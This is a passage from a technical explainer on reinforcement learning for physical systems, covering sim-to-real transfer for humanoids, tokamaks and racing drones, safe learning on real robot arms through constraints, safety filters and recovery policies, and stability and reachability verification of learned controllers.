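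After a first test on the machine, the engineer can use the recorded data to correct the simulator. One method is to fit a model to the difference between predicted and measured motion, add that model to the simulator and continue training there. This can account for effects that nobody has identified, but only under conditions similar to those recorded. The policy can also continue learning on the machine itself, which puts the hardware at risk.

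### A walking humanoid in 15 minutes

Each correction to the simulator means training again, so shorter training allows more corrections. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in about 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card. They ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel and used FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of SAC and TD3 designed for such large-scale simulation. (FlashSAC's 20 minutes for a G1 on flat ground is a similar figure.)

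The simulated robots walked on flat and rough ground. The program randomised friction, body mass, joint controller gains and the delay before each action, and also the centre of mass for the G1. It pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. A curriculum raised the penalties as the robots stayed up for longer. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but this one had fewer than ten, which made the settings easier to tune.

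Contrary to the usual advice for TD3 and SAC, training worked better with the average of the two critics' predictions than with the lower one. Seo and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that taking the lower prediction is harmful in networks with layer normalisation.

Both algorithms learned much faster than PPO in wall-clock time, and PPO performed poorly under the frequent pushes. The team used 16,384 parallel simulations on four larger graphics cards to train for copying human movements. A physical G1 then danced for more than two minutes and lifted a box. An earlier project, BeyondMimic, had used minimal randomisation for this kind of task, but Seo and colleagues found that more randomisation made the real robot's behaviour steadier.

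The hardware results are demonstrations without success rates or fall counts, so they show that the policies can transfer but not how reliably. The 15 minutes also cover only one training run, not the work of building the simulator and finding settings that make training this fast.

### Plasma control on two tokamaks

Degrave's team at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second to control the plasma's position, shape and current.

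The simulator computes the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, and solves circuit equations for the coils and surrounding metal. The researchers used data from the machine to model noise and delay in the sensors, and delay and voltage offset in the power supplies. They randomised the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments. When a rollout reached conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, they ended it with a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions.

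They used the same approach for a fault in the power supplies, which could stick at zero output when a coil's current changed direction. The reward discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage and pass through zero quickly.

Training used 5,000 parallel copies of the simulator and usually took one to three days. The policies then ran on TCV without further adjustment. In a test of basic control, the plasma's boundary was off by 0.75 cm (root mean square) and its current by 0.62 kA, where the aims were 2 cm and 5 kA. The boundary measurement is accurate only to about 1 cm. More difficult shapes had errors of up to 1.6 cm, and some quantities settled slightly away from their targets. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) addressed such lasting errors. It reports that shape accuracy improved by up to 65% in simulation, that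 new tasks trained in a third of the time or less, and that experiments on TCV confirmed the simulated results.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) brought control from raw magnetic signals to DIII-D, a tokamak in the United States. Sorokin's team then trained a policy for DIII-D to follow changing plasma shapes with some sensors missing. Their simulator includes the machine's power supplies and shared circuits. In each rollout, it disabled each magnetic sensor with a probability of 30% and switched the target every 0.25 seconds among 120 shapes from past experiments.

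The researchers also measured how much accuracy this randomisation sacrificed. On the machine, 33 of the 114 sensors were out of use. In simulation, a policy trained for exactly those missing sensors had an average shape error of 3.4 cm, compared with 4.1 cm for the randomised policy, which was trained with 30% of the sensors disabled. Disabling only 10% in training raised the error to 5.4 cm. Disabling 50% lowered it slightly to 3.9 cm, but for some target shapes the plasma lost its intended configuration completely.

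They also ran the policy in a second simulator, written independently of the first, with the same targets as in the DIII-D experiments. The table gives errors in centimetres, first for the overall shape and then for the *X-point*, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself.

| Target | Training simulator | Second simulator | DIII-D | Classical controller, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
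| First experiment | 4.0 / 1.0 | 4.5 / 2.8 | 3.4 / 6.9 | 1.9 / 1.0 |
| Second experiment, first position | 4.2 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.4 |
| Second experiment, second position | 5.6 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 2.6 | 3.2 / 4.2 | 2.7 / 2.8 |

On the real machine, the overall shape was more accurate than in either simulator, but the X-point was less accurate. The largest X-point error was 6.9 cm, and no comparable error appeared in simulation. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the real magnetic readings may have a constant offset, which the machine's usual software already corrects for.

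In the second simulator, the classical controller, which engineers had tuned for these conditions, had a smaller shape error than the learned policy on all three targets. The learned policy's main advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors. The evidence for how well it transfers is still limited, with only two experiments on the machine.

### Two ways to win a drone race

Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift, a drone that raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. They relied on measurements of the drone's dynamics instead of randomising them. Their simulator included aerodynamic forces fitted to flight data, a battery model, and a copy of the onboard flight controller that predicted motor commands to within 1%. They first trained a policy with PPO, then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position. They used these flights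 to model the remaining errors in the simulated motion and in the drone's estimate of its own position. They added both error models to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. A second round of fitting and training changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

Swift also outperformed a policy trained using domain randomisation. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics, noisier position estimates or both, Swift succeeded every time, while the other policy did not complete a lap. Swift had an advantage in this comparison because its training had included data on the real errors. Given the same data on position errors, the other policy improved but still did not finish reliably.

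Randomisation worked much better for a team at Delft University of Technology, whose drone beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025 (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026). The drone had a single camera, and the rules allowed no external tracking. The simulator used equations with about 30 physical parameters, and the team varied nearly all of these by 40 to 50% for most of their policies. During the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the basic model but stayed mostly within 30% of it.

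The two results may differ because the Delft team started from a better model. They had added drag terms after fast flights showed they were needed, whereas the randomised policy in the Swift comparison was trained around simplified dynamics. A wide range of simulated dynamics is more likely to include those of the real machine if the range is centred close to them.

The fastest Delft policy finished two laps in about 16.6 seconds, while the most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The fastest policy was trained with narrower randomisation ranges for several parameters, but it also had a different reward, so the difference in speed cannot be attributed to randomisation alone.

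Simulated lap times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crash rates poorly because the simulator did not model errors in the drone's vision. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough to rank policies by speed and still predict their safety poorly.

### Moving to the real system in stages

These projects suggest an order for the transfer that exposes many faults before they can do damage:

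1. Test the policy in the training simulator under conditions outside the training ranges, including longer delays and stronger motors. For the gain of 1.9, raising the input strength by 20% would be enough to show the problem.
2. Run it in a second simulator with different code. A policy that works in only one of them may depend on an error in that simulator.
3. Run it on the computer that will control the machine. On TCV the policy had 50 microseconds to compute each action, and the team checked the timing of every policy before use.
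4. Start on the real machine with a mild task and a cautious policy. After a crash or repair, the Delft team flew a slower policy first and used the images from that flight to recalibrate the camera. On TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma before the learned policy took over.
5. Increase the speed or difficulty gradually, record every run, and compare it with a simulated run that has the same starting state and commands.

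When the real and simulated runs differ, changing one part of the simulator at a time makes it easier to find the cause. Widening all the randomisation ranges at once might remove the failure, but the engineer would not learn what caused it, and the policy might perform worse.

### Tracing a failure to the missing physics

How a policy fails on the machine is often a clue to what the simulator left out. In the one-state system, an input that is too strong makes the deviation change sign at every step. The one-step delay also causes a growing oscillation, but with a gain of 1.1 each full cycle takes about six steps.

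| What happens on the machine | What the simulator may lack | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A growing oscillation | Delay, or the motor's true strength | Time and size of the response to a sudden command |
| A constant error in one quantity | A sensor offset | Readings in a known position |
| Small commands have no effect | Static friction, or a power supply that sticks near zero | Response to slowly increasing commands |
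| Performance falls during a run | A draining battery or heating motors | Voltage and temperature over time |
| Movement from the simulation does not occur, or the feet slip | Realistic contact and friction | Contact forces, and whether rapid foot motion moves the simulated robot |
| Failures only in the fastest manoeuvres | Sensor limits, vibration or high-speed drag | Raw sensor values just before the failure |
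| Speed matches the simulation but crashes are more frequent | Errors in vision or position estimates | Estimated position against recorded images |

The same failure can have several causes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the command may have arrived late. Identifying the cause requires data from each component.

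The Delft drone's crashes had causes of this kind. Some happened in sharp turns, where the motors' thrust and the frame's vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the drone misjudged its position. Bahnam and colleagues detected these sensor failures by comparing the measured acceleration with their model's prediction, and had the drone use the predicted value when the sensor failed. One policy crashed in two of four flights before this change and completed all three flights after it. Two other crashes followed interference from a camera cable that bent under acceleration and touched other electronics. That problem required a hardware repair but no retraining.

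## Training on the real system without damaging it

Some tasks have no simulator accurate enough to train in. Plugging in a connector, for example, depends on friction, bending parts and tight fits, which contact simulators reproduce poorly. The robot therefore has to learn on real connectors, and some of the actions it tries break them.

### Broken parts in 22 insertion tasks

*Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) describes a two-year study of 22 insertion tasks on 22 robot arms. Each arm learned to insert one object, such as a USB plug, a mains plug or a key, with clearances from 1 mm down to less than 0.1 mm. The arms made a combined 462,000 attempts with PPO and SAC, all on real hardware.

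The researchers gave the two algorithms increasing amounts of physical structure. At first the policy commanded each of the arm's seven joints. It then commanded the gripper directly, so it no longer had to learn which joint movements push a plug straight down. Next, experts scaled the commands for each task to allow enough force and favour the useful directions. In the last version, the program also reduced exploratory noise as successes accumulated. The table gives the average success rate in per cent, using the better of PPO and SAC on each task.

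| Structure given to the policy | Force commands | Velocity commands |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the joints | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Commands to the gripper | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Gripper commands scaled for each task | 27.0 | 29.1 |
| Scaled commands and shrinking noise | too dangerous to run in full | 46.2 |

With the most structure, PPO averaged 37.4% success and SAC 40.2%. The paper compares these figures with a 5.7% baseline that used force commands. With velocity commands, both algorithms started at 0.7%, so the improvement with the same type of command was even larger. Results varied widely by object, from success on every attempt with a printed ellipsoid to at most 13% with a USB-C plug.

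The paper's own method, Tactile Skill, solved all 22 tasks, a reported success rate of 100%. It divides each task into approach, contact and insertion, and searches over 33 numbers, such as the speed of first contact, arm stiffness and pushing force.

Adding structure did not always reduce damage. Scaling the force commands raised average success from 7.5% to 27.0%, but it also damaged the most objects. SAC damaged or destroyed 26 objects and PPO 31, each over 33,000 recorded attempts, or roughly one object per 1,100 to 1,300 attempts. Force commands with shrinking noise destroyed so much that Voigt and Haddadin did not run them on all the tasks. Tactile Skill caused no damage beyond normal wear.

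Force commands are dangerous because nothing stops the arm from speeding up before it makes contact. If a constant 10 N pushes an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg through 5 cm of free space, the arm hits the socket at about 0.45 m/s. Velocity commands and Tactile Skill both use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring. Even at the stiffest setting Tactile Skill allows, 2,000 N/m, the spring force on a plug stuck 5 mm from its intended position is only 10 N.

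### How far the comparison can be trusted

The 100% and the 40% measure different things. For PPO and SAC, the success rate is the share of the last 100 training attempts that worked, averaged over three runs. For Tactile Skill, a task counts as solved once a single setting of the 33 numbers succeeds three times in a row. A setting that works 80% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding in three consecutive attempts.

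Only 4 of 211 Tactile Skill runs failed to find a solution. But while the method was still searching, 3% of its attempts with one type of key succeeded, compared with 92% of SAC's last 100 attempts with the same key. Four industrial jobs provide better evidence of reliability. Tactile Skill ran each job at least 50 times in a row, with up to 23 subtasks per run, and had only one subtask failure, although the system could retry automatically.

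The training budget also matters. PPO and SAC had 500 attempts per run, each lasting at most five seconds, for a total of no more than 42 minutes of motion. Tactile Skill had only 160 attempts, but it was tuning 33 parameters, while PPO and SAC were training networks with more than 130,000 parameters. In a side experiment, SAC with joint commands could not reliably insert simple printed pegs even with 2 mm of clearance. This suggests that 500 attempts were too few for this setup even without difficult contact.

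All the methods used a target position that a person had taught in advance, and rigid fixtures held the sockets, so the study does not show how well the methods would handle a camera's errors. Voigt and Haddadin designed the winning method themselves and did not compare it with other structured methods. Haddadin declares a potential conflict of interest as the inventor of the robot arm's technology.

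The study supports choosing carefully what the algorithm may vary, and putting a low-level controller with limited stiffness between the policy and the motors. It is not an argument against model-free learning as such, because Tactile Skill, like random search over a small set of gains, tries settings and times the insertion without predicting how the plug will move.

### Limiting the average number of failures

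A penalty for falling leaves the designer to guess how large it has to be. *Constrained training* sets a limit on failures instead and adjusts the penalty to meet it:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and C(π) is its expected *safety cost* per rollout. The program counts the safety cost separately from the reward, for example by adding 1 for each fall. The designer chooses the limit d.

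The *Lagrangian method* turns this into an ordinary training problem with an adjustable price λ for each unit of safety cost:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

The algorithm changes the policy to raise L, then updates the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( C(π) − d ) )

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.01 falls per rollout, the robot is falling in 5% of rollouts, and η is 100. The price of a fall rises by 4 points of reward. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and drops again if the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be.

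Tomilin and colleagues tested this method with PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The final policy met the limit in 96% of the 24 cases, compared with 12% for PPO without a constraint and 50% for PPO with a fixed penalty. But among policies that met the limit, it earned the highest reward in only 2 cases. P3O, which increases its penalty while a policy exceeds the limit, earned the highest reward in 8 cases but met the limit in only 71%.

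A policy that meets the limit can still damage the system. A limit of 0.01 falls per rollout permits about 10 falls in 1,000 rollouts. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can also meet it despite a rare disaster. For example, a policy with no safety cost in 99 rollouts and a cost of 2,500 in one meets a limit of 25. Checking the limit also takes many trials, since an engineer needs about 300 rollouts without a fall to be 95% confident that the fall rate is below 0.01.

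Many constrained algorithms also ensure safety only once they have converged, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The Lagrangian method, for example, raises the penalty for falling only after it has measured too many falls. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on hardware it is a reason to add a safeguard that acts before each command reaches the motors.

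### Checking each action before it runs

A safety filter, also called a *shield*, checks each action before it reaches the machine and replaces an unsafe one, usually with the nearest action that passes the check.

Many filters use a *barrier condition*. Let h(x) be the margin that remains before the system reaches a limit, so that h is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The condition is

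h(x′) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)

where x′ is the next state and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that a single step may use. If the condition holds at every step, the margin can shrink but never becomes negative.

Take a system that moves according to

x′ = x + 0.1u

and must stay at or below x = 1. The margin is 1 − x. If each step may use at most half of it, the condition becomes 0.1u ≤ 0.5(1 − x), or

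u ≤ 5(1 − x)

At x = 0.9, the filter allows actions up to 0.5. If the policy outputs u = 1, which would take the system to the limit, the filter cuts the action to 0.5 and x moves to 0.95. The next action can be at most 0.25, so the system approaches the limit without reaching it.

The calculation assumes an input strength of 0.1. If the true strength is 0.25, the filtered action of 0.5 takes x to 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.025, which exceeds the limit even though the filter worked as designed. An engineer who knows only that the strength is at most 0.25 can use that bound in the condition. The filter then allows actions only up to 0.2 at x = 0.9.

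| True input strength | x after one step, filter designed for 0.1 | x after one step, filter designed for up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 1.025 | 0.95 |

The cautious filter works for all three strengths, but it slows the system near the limit if the motor is actually weak.

Real machines also have momentum, so the margin has to be the distance to a limit minus the distance needed to stop. A vehicle that travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop. If it is 0.4 m from a wall, no action can prevent a collision. The filter therefore has to intervene while the vehicle can still stop in time, which requires knowing how hard it can brake, including on a wet floor.

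### A guarantee needs a model even when learning does not

PPO or SAC can train the policy without using the 0.1 in the example. But the filter has to predict what an action will do before the system executes it, so it needs an equation, or at least a bound on how far the system can move.

Data alone cannot replace this knowledge. Suppose a robot has safely tried every action up to 0.5. An engineer cannot infer from those trials whether an action of 0.6 is safe without assuming something about how the response changes between the two, for example that it changes smoothly. More generally, Vignola and colleagues state that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the system's unknown dynamics.

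Their own method is model-based. To provide a safety guarantee, it learns a statistical model of the system and draws many possible versions of the dynamics from it. Each new policy has to keep its expected safety cost below a tightened limit in every version. If at least one version is close enough to the real system, the policy also meets the original limit on that system. As the robot collects data, the versions become more alike and the policy can be less cautious.

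The method can need many versions. If each has a 1% chance of being close enough to the truth, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance that at least one is, and if the chance is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but then the formal guarantee no longer applies. The method also needs enough prior knowledge to identify, before training begins, at least one policy that is safe for every plausible version. The guarantee limits only the expected cost of each rollout, so some rollouts may still end in failure.

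### Letting another controller take over

A filter changes one action at a time, but a robot that has started to fall may need a sequence of corrections. A *recovery policy* takes control for several steps, brings the robot back to a safe state and returns control to the policy being trained.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) builds this takeover around two regions. The outer region contains all the states the machine is allowed to reach. The learning policy may act only in a smaller region inside it, and a controller designed from a physical model takes over when the state reaches the smaller region's edge. The gap between the two regions allows for delays. If a robot is turning at 50° a second and the takeover needs 0.1 seconds to have any effect, the gap must be at least 5° wide.

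The model-based controller's actions also become training data for an off-policy algorithm. As the machine gets closer to the outer limit, the algorithm draws more of each batch from these corrections. In a simple version with one state x and limits at −1 and 1, the share is x², so at x = 0.9 it is 81%. This keeps rare but dangerous situations in the training batches even when ordinary steps far outnumber them. Mao and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. They describe its safety as assured, but that holds only if the controller can bring the machine back from the edge of the inner region.

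Takeovers can also distort learning. Suppose the learning policy tips a robot too far, the recovery policy straightens it, and the rollout ends with a high reward. If PPO treats every action in that rollout as the learning policy's, it credits that policy with the recovery policy's corrections. Weighting the recovery steps by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing them does not always help, because a deterministic recovery policy has no probability density to divide by.

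Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, found a simple correction. In the derivation of REINFORCE, the terms for the system's response drop out because they do not depend on the policy's parameters θ. The recovery policy does not depend on θ either, so its terms drop out for the same reason:

∇J(θ) = E [ R(τ) Σₜ mₜ ∇log π_θ(uₜ | xₜ) ]

Here mₜ is 1 when the learning policy acted and 0 when the recovery policy did, and R(τ) is the total reward of the rollout τ. The takeovers still affect the reward, but the algorithm changes only the probabilities of actions that the learning policy chose.

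Daneshmand and colleagues added this correction to PPO and compared it with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. Falls during training dropped by a factor of 255 on Half-Cheetah, 43 on the four-legged Ant and 21 on the Unitree Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of ordinary PPO.

The Ant's recovery policy was the weakest, and 8.7% of its takeovers ended in a fall. Even so, SafeExplorer reached the target reward of 2,250 with every seed, while five rival methods never did. One reason is that it also trains the main policy to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. This raised the Ant's reward by about 2,500.

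The reductions depend on already having a recovery policy. The researchers trained theirs separately in simulation, and the comparison does not count falls during that training. The method needed 8 million steps on two of the robots and 16 million on the Go1. At 50 actions a second, those steps would take 44 and 89 hours on hardware, respectively. The method is more likely to be useful for adjusting a policy that already works in simulation than for training a physical robot from scratch.

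### Predicting danger from data

Neither a barrier condition nor a fixed safe region is easy to write for a task such as USB insertion, where the danger depends on camera images, cable positions and contact forces. A learned critic can estimate the risk instead. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train one with the target

y = c + (1 − c) γ Q(x′, u′)

where c is 1 if the step was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and Q(x′, u′) is the predicted risk of the next action. The critic works like the one in SAC, except that it predicts danger instead of reward. With γ = 0.9, an unsafe event that is certain to happen three steps later gives a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

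Such a critic may be wrong about actions unlike those in its training data, so SEVI also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In the USB task, a recovery policy took over when the risk reached 0.65 or the uncertainty reached 0.45. Excessive force and contact with protected parts of a motherboard both counted as unsafe. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions on a real arm, then tested each final policy 50 times.

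| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard system for training on real robots, with no takeover | 56 | 71% |
| SAC with a penalty for unsafe events | 37 | 70% |
| Takeover based on an ordinary risk critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty estimate | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

SEVI had the fewest unsafe events and the highest success rate, so the protection did not hinder learning. But it still had one unsafe event every 12 minutes on average, and there were only three sessions per method. The critic detected 82% of unsafe rollouts under familiar conditions but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and moved the cables. Shithil and Liu say that the method does not guarantee zero violations.

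Preparing the protection also required failures, since the critic learned from recorded ones and setting its thresholds took another 50 failed rollouts. The table's totals omit these failures because they count only events during the training sessions. An engineer can stage such failures at low speed or with cheap parts, but should include them when estimating how many connectors the project will use.

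Takeovers cause another problem for off-policy learning. If a recovery policy always blocks an action that the critic overestimates, no data arrive to correct the error, and the learning policy may keep proposing the action. One remedy, which Daneshmand and colleagues describe in an earlier method called Recovery RL, is to record the takeover's outcome under the action that the learning policy proposed. The critic then learns what happens when the policy proposes that action with the protection active, but not what would have happened without the protection.

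### Demonstrations and human takeover

Random exploration is most dangerous at the start of training, when the policy is still untrained. In the study of 22 insertion tasks, PPO and SAC each took 1,000 exploratory steps before their first update. Demonstrations can replace much of this early trial and error. On the USB task, SEVI and the systems it was compared with used 50 successful demonstrations alongside new experience throughout training.

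This may help explain why even SERL, which had no takeover, reached 71% success. In Voigt and Haddadin's study, the best result for PPO or SAC on a USB-A plug was 82% with scaled force commands, the setup that broke the most parts, and 23% with velocity commands. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since SERL also had camera images and more time. Voigt and Haddadin argue that demonstrations provide physical structure, because a person guiding the plug already allows for friction and bending.

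Successful demonstrations rarely include situations where something has begun to go wrong. Shithil and Liu therefore recorded another 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from a near failure, and trained the recovery policy on these before the main training began. Learning by trial and error would have been risky for this policy, because it acts mostly in states where a mistake causes damage.

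A person can also take over during training. This works best for problems that develop slowly, such as an arm drifting towards the edge of its workspace. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels more than 10 cm in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react, so preventing a hard impact with a connector requires automatic limits on force and speed instead of human supervision. The engineer should record whether the person or the policy chose each action, since human corrections can distort an on-policy update just as a recovery policy's corrections can.

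### Inspecting the machine between runs

Damage that nobody notices can spoil the training data. A worn plug has more clearance and less friction than a new one, so the policy may learn to insert a plug that no longer resembles the real product. If a key slips sideways in the gripper, the taught target position is wrong, and the algorithm receives low rewards for good actions. Both problems occurred in Voigt and Haddadin's study, along with broken connector pins, a shattered HDMI plug and a cracked gripper mount.

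They inspected the robots and parts before and after every run and replaced parts once wear had begun to change the task. A camera recorded each attempt, which helped them find when something had broken. They then discarded and repeated every attempt made since the last inspection that had found the part intact. More frequent inspections take time, but fewer attempts are lost when a pin breaks.

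## Checking a learned controller before and during use

At the end of training, an engineer has a policy and a record of its average performance under the test conditions. The engineer cannot tell from these scores whether the system would keep settling after the test, or how much the machine could change before the policy lost control of it. Both have to be checked separately, and the checks that provide a proof work only on systems much smaller than a humanoid robot.

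### How a delay makes the best gain unstable

The one-state system xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ has its lowest cost at a gain of 0.703. Suppose that each command now reaches the motor d steps late, perhaps because a software update has slowed the robot's computer. The system then moves according to

x(t + 1) = 1.1 x(t) − 0.703 x(t − d)

Its motion is a mixture of terms of the form zᵗ, where z is a root of

z^(d+1) − 1.1 z^d + 0.703 = 0

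The deviation dies away if every root is smaller than 1 in size, and grows if any root is larger.

| Delay | Gains that keep the system stable | Largest root at a gain of 0.703 | What the deviation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.40 | Shrinks by 60% a step |
| One step | 0.1 to 1 | 0.84 | Oscillates and shrinks by 16% a step |
| Two steps | 0.1 to 0.59 | 1.05 | Oscillates and grows by 5% a step |

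With two steps of delay, a deviation that starts at 1 swings to −1.57 at step 7 and 2.07 at step 12. If the robot acts 50 times a second, it can tolerate a 20-millisecond delay, but a 40-millisecond delay makes the oscillation grow nearly 150-fold in two seconds.

Testing without the delay does not reveal the problem, because a gain of 0.703 scores best without it. A gain of 0.45 scores 17% worse without delay, so it ranks lower, but it keeps the system stable even with two steps of delay.

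### Stability margins

A *stability margin* is how much one property of the loop can change before the system becomes unstable. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the strength of the response can increase before that happens. At a gain of 0.703, one step of delay cuts the gain margin from about three to 1.4.

The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, measured as an angle in the cycle of an oscillation. For the undelayed system it is about 63°, at a frequency where one time step is about 39° of a cycle. The system can therefore tolerate a delay of 63/39, or about 1.6 steps, so it remains stable with one step of delay but not two. An engineer can calculate this before any delay occurs.

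Theory guarantees stability margins for an LQR controller with full state feedback in continuous time, which Postlethwaite (2000) lists in the email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*. The gain can rise without limit or fall by half, and the loop can tolerate at least 60° of phase lag. Controllers that act in discrete steps approach these margins only as the steps get shorter. The guarantee also covers less delay in a faster loop, since 60° of lag is a sixth of a second at one cycle per second but only 17 milliseconds at ten.

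The guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy sensors, as in LQG. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the optimal LQG controller has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle proved this with a system that has two states, one input and one sensor. Let q be the weight on deviations and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The optimal controller fails if the real input is stronger than expected by a factor of more than

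1 + 1 / (d f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

With q and σ both equal to 1, an input 6% too strong is enough to make the system unstable. With both at 100 the limit is 0.7%, and with both at 1,000 it is 0.09%. Each of these controllers minimizes the average cost for its problem. Doyle noted that the same can happen with systems that are stable on their own, and concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

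A neural network trained on noisy observations has no guaranteed stability margins. Domain randomisation may widen the margins but does not measure them. In a simulator, the engineer can multiply the policy's commands by 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the robot starts to oscillate, then run a separate test that increases the delay until it oscillates. These tests make one change at a time, but a real machine's response to commands may become both stronger and slower.

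### Searching for the worst disturbance

The worst-case cost from H-infinity control measures how badly a control loop handles disturbances at a particular frequency. In Hu and colleagues' formulation, the square of this cost is the largest total cost that can result from any disturbance whose squared values sum to at most 1.

| Disturbance at a gain of 0.703 | Total cost, no delay | Total cost, one step of delay |
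|---|---|---|
| A single push of size 1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| The worst disturbance of the same total energy | 4.1 | 30 |

Without delay, the worst disturbance is a small push in the same direction for many steps. With one step of delay, it is a push that alternates direction, completing a cycle about every 7.5 steps, which is close to the loop's own oscillation. The delay nearly triples the cost of a single push and increases the worst-case cost about sevenfold.

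No formula gives the worst disturbance for a walking robot, so the engineer has to search for it. An optimiser can adjust the pushes, the friction and the starting position to make the robot fall. The engineer can then replay any fall it finds and look for the cause. If the search finds no falls, a different search might still find one.

### Lyapunov certificates

A *Lyapunov function* V gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V by at least a fixed percentage, the system must approach the target. In LQR, the total future cost xᵀP_Kx is such a function, because each step reduces it by the cost of that step.

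Finding a suitable V can be difficult even for a stable system. In the one-state system with one step of delay, x² does not work because it increases as the state rises from 1 to 1.1 before the first command arrives. A valid V must also depend on the command that has not yet arrived.

For a nonlinear system, a certificate usually covers only a region around the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the conditions. Take the states inside a chosen box where V is below some level ρ. From each of them, the next state must stay inside the box, and

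V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(state)

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

The condition can also allow for disturbances that add at most ν to V at each step. The system then stays in the region as long as ν/κ is no greater than ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, ρ must be at least 0.5. Under these disturbances, the system stays near the target but may never settle on it.

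An algorithm can train V as a second neural network alongside the policy, but training checks the condition only at sampled states. Davydov (2025) notes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that penalising instability at these states typically does not guarantee stability elsewhere.

A *verifier* therefore has to cover every state in the region. It divides the region into boxes, calculates guaranteed bounds for each box, and splits any box where the bounds are too loose. In the undelayed one-state system, each step multiplies x by 0.397, so V = x² always falls. For x between 0.1 and 1, a simple verifier finds that the next V is at most 0.158 and the current V is at least 0.01, so it can't rule out an increase. If it splits the interval at 0.25 and 0.5, all three pieces pass.

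An interval that contains zero, however small, never passes this simple test. Verification is also difficult near the target with more capable verifiers, because the decrease in V approaches zero there. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) therefore excludes a small area around the target. Under further conditions, its certificate can show that the system ends up near the target, but not that the system converges exactly to it.

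They certified neural controllers for an inverted pendulum and a path-following system. Training both networks from random weights often failed, so they first trained the policy to copy an LQR controller, then trained V for that policy. They then trained the two together, adding states where a search had found V rising to the training data. They also chose network designs that make V positive automatically, so they only had to verify that it decreases. Like a safety filter, the verifier needs a model of the system.

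### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* checks whether the system can enter an unsafe state within a given time, whereas a Lyapunov certificate concerns whether it settles. The analysis starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, and repeats this for each time step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. If one does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated set may be larger than the set of states the system can actually reach.

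The excess can build up quickly. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. After one step without delay, the true range is 0.357 to 0.437. A program that bounds 1.1x and −0.703x separately and adds the results gets 0.217 to 0.577, because it treats the two terms as independent even though both contain the same x. The true range shrinks at every step, but the calculated one widens by 80% each time and is nearly 4 wide after five steps. Good tools keep track of such connections, which takes more computing.

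The same verifiers can check a barrier condition over a whole region. Each proof covers only the equations given to the verifier. A certificate for the undelayed system at a gain of 0.703 is correct, but the real machine will still diverge if its commands arrive two steps late. The engineer can include the delay and a range of motor strengths in the equations, but has to know that they matter.

### How large a system can be verified

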